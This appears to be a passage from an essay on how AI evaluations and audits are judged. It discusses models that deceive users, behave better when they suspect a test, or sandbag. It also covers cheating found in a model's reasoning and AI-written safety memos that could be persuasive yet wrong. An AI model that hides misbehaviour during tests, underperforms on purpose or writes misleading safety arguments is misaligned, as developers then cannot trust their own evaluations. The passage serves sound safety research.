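Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each term. The comparison between models therefore includes uncertainty about the judge's bias, even after someone has accepted the judge as good enough. The method still needs human scores as a reference, and it can't detect a kind of deception that fools both people and the judge.

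Researchers wrote the 111 instructions to provoke bad behaviour, so the share of transcripts with deception does not estimate how often a model deceives its users. Running the same instructions on two models gives a better basis for comparing them, though a model that does well on these scenarios might do badly on others.

Extrapolation is the weakest step. According to IT Brief New Zealand, models may detect signs of testing and change their behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the difficult situations it treats as real and in 1% of those it treats as possible tests. If it treats 20% of the audit's scenarios as possible tests, it will misbehave in 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% of them. If the next version has the same two misbehaviour rates but treats 80% of the scenarios as possible tests, the figure falls to 2.8%.

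The newer version looks about three times safer, although only its ability to recognise a test has improved. More transcripts and a more accurate judge would just measure the 2.8% more precisely. Researchers can make scenarios more realistic, or compare the model's behaviour in transcripts where it mentions a possible test with the rest. That comparison will mislead them if the model often suspects a test without saying so.

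For safety decisions, an audit that finds bad behaviour is much more useful than one that finds none. A single transcript in which a model deceives its user, confirmed by a careful reader, can justify delaying a release. A clean audit supports some confidence, but how much depends on how often the model thought it was being tested.

### AI-written arguments about alignment

Suppose a model writes a ten-page memo arguing that its more capable successor will remain honest even when it could gain by lying. The memo's argument is that training rewarded honesty throughout and that a model with honest habits has no reason to abandon them. The developer has to decide how much weight to give the memo.

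All four steps are difficult here. Experts may disagree about whether the argument is sound. The memo is about one question, and few comparable questions have known answers. Its conclusion is about a system that doesn't exist yet, in situations nobody can safely create as a test. The decision could be among the most important the company makes.

In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and he calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". He hopes that AI systems could do a huge amount of the checkable work, which would then help people automate the conceptual work safely.

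Disputes over errors are easier to settle in mathematics, where there is a definite way to check. OpenAI released a large set of AI-produced results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Once someone points out a sign error, others can confirm it by checking. The honesty memo may contain an equally serious mistake, such as assuming that habits formed when lying had no advantage will survive when it has one, but a defender can dispute whether that is a mistake at all.

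In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter replied that conceptual progress also matters a great deal in ordinary science. If so, AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models good at it, and alignment research would benefit. This is a fair reason to expect models to get better at conceptual thinking, but it helps less with the problem of evaluating that thinking. A biologist with a confused concept will probably get measurements that make no sense, while someone with a confused theory of how a very powerful AI system would behave may get no such warning until it is too late.

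In the same discussion, Carlsmith agreed that it is very possible that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, the checkable work might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems before it helps much with the conceptual work. This is one reason he thinks it is important to restrain capabilities development as well.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding which lines of research deserve more resources. Another is choosing what to measure, because researchers can't put an AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they have to study substitutes,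 such as its honesty in tests.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI system doing such tasks could produce a convincing but disastrously misleading safety assessment even if it isn't trying to sabotage the work. A larger panel of experts would not help if most found the same bad argument persuasive, and training an AI on their ratings could make it good at writing such arguments.

Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith's hope and this warning is about whether success on checkable research would carry over to conceptual questions. A model that reasons carefully about experiments might also reason carefully about concepts, or it might be careful only where mistakes have consequences in training. Researchers can partly test this by collecting arguments that people wrote before an experiment settled the matter, then asking graders who don't know the result which arguments are best. Marcoci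 and colleagues did something similar with puzzles. But the results may be in recent models' training data, and questions that an experiment can settle may be easier than those it can't.

Expert ratings of conceptual arguments would also be useful if the experts came from opposing schools of thought, graded independently and could mark more than one verdict as reasonable. Researchers could use them to check whether an LLM judge recognises standard mistakes and whether it favours one school.

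A developer that has to use the memo now can break it into smaller claims. Someone can check the training records to see whether training rewarded honesty throughout. A second model can look for situations in which an honest habit would fail, and researchers can test existing models in some of those situations. These checks may be enough to reject a bad memo. A memo that passes them still depends on the assumption that a more capable model will be like the current one in the relevant way, and the developer should not overlook that assumption because the argument got good marks.

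### Showing an ability and ruling one out

One genuine success shows that a model can do something, at least sometimes. Failures are less direct evidence that it can't, because they only put an upper limit on how often it succeeds under the test conditions. As with equivalence tests, a small study leaves that limit high.

Take a developer that gives a model 30 independent tasks, each of which asks it to plan a break-in to a different simulated computer network. Graders judge whether each plan would work, and none of the plans passes. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is

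(1 − *p*)³⁰

With a success rate of 10%, the chance of failing all 30 tasks is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is 9.5%, the rate at which this chance is 5%. The "rule of three" approximates the limit by dividing 3 by the number of tasks, which gives 3/30 = 10%.

This assumes that the graders would recognise every plan that works. If they recognise only 80% of them, perhaps because some are unusual, a model with a success rate of *p* passes only 0.8*p* of its tasks. The 10% limit applies to 0.8*p*, so the limit for *p* is 0.10 / 0.8 = 12.5%. If the graders recognise only half, the limit for *p* is 20%.

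The tasks also have to be independent. If the developer had used ten networks, let the model try each one three times, and got the same result on all three attempts at each network, there would be only ten independent observations. The exact upper limit would then be 26%, or 32% with graders who recognise 80% of successes. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 independent tasks with perfect graders and about 375 with the 80% graders.

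Even a low success rate may matter. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success on each try, the probability of succeeding at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With a 1% chance on each try, it is 18%.

Grading mistakes are easier to catch when the claim is that a model *can* do something than when the claim is that it can't. If graders wrongly pass 2% of failed plans, there is a 45% chance that they will pass at least one of 30 failed plans, so a single pass is weak evidence on its own. But the developer has only one plan to check, and can pay an expert to try it on the simulated network. If the graders have missed a success, it could be any of the 30 plans they marked as failures, and someone has to recheck all 30.

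A success can also mislead if the model cheated, received help or saw the answer in training. A failure can mislead if the model had too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt, or if it deliberately did badly. Anyone who claims that a model can't do something should therefore show that it failed even after a serious effort to get its best performance.

When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it checked whether its results might overstate or understate the model's abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look more capable than it was. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR further confidence that its results were not misleading.

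That evidence is valuable, but it depends on the model's written reasoning being a reasonably accurate record of its thinking and on the developer answering truthfully. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A year later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

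Even tests with an automatic answer key can misstate what a model can do. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI stopped using a popular coding benchmark because some tests rejected correct programs, which made models look less able than they were, and because answers had leaked into training data, which made them look more able. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but five months later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. OpenAI noted that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

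### What each mistake costs

Which mistake is worse depends on whether people fear the ability or plan to rely on it:

| Ability | If the grades are too low | If the grades are too high |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | The developer releases a dangerous model without enough safeguards | The developer restricts a harmless model, and users lose the benefit |
| Analysing a safety problem | The developer does without useful help | The developer acts on flawed analysis |

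For a dangerous ability, a developer can compare the two costs directly. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the ability, *H* the expected harm from releasing it without safeguards if it does, and *S* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Safeguards are worth having if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *S*

or, rearranged, if *q* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *H*). If the harm would be 50 times as costly as the unnecessary safeguards, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

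Grading quality can affect which side of the threshold the developer is on. Suppose that before the test with 30 networks, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can plan a working break-in 10% of the time and a 70% chance that it can't do it at all. If graders recognise every success, 30 failing grades lower the 30% to 1.8%, and the developer can do without the safeguards. If they recognise only 80% of successes, the same grades lower it to 3.4%, and the developer should keep the safeguards.

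These numbers are invented, and real consequences are much harder to estimate, particularly when the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. Harm from an attack may also be impossible to undo, while a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction a few months later. But the calculation shows why developers shouldn't grade with the same strictness for every purpose. To rule out a dangerous ability, graders should pass anything that might work and let experts weed out the false alarms, so an LLM judge that seldom gives a pass is dangerous here. The same judge is a safe choice when developers want to rely on a model's analysis, because graders should then fail anything they can't verify.
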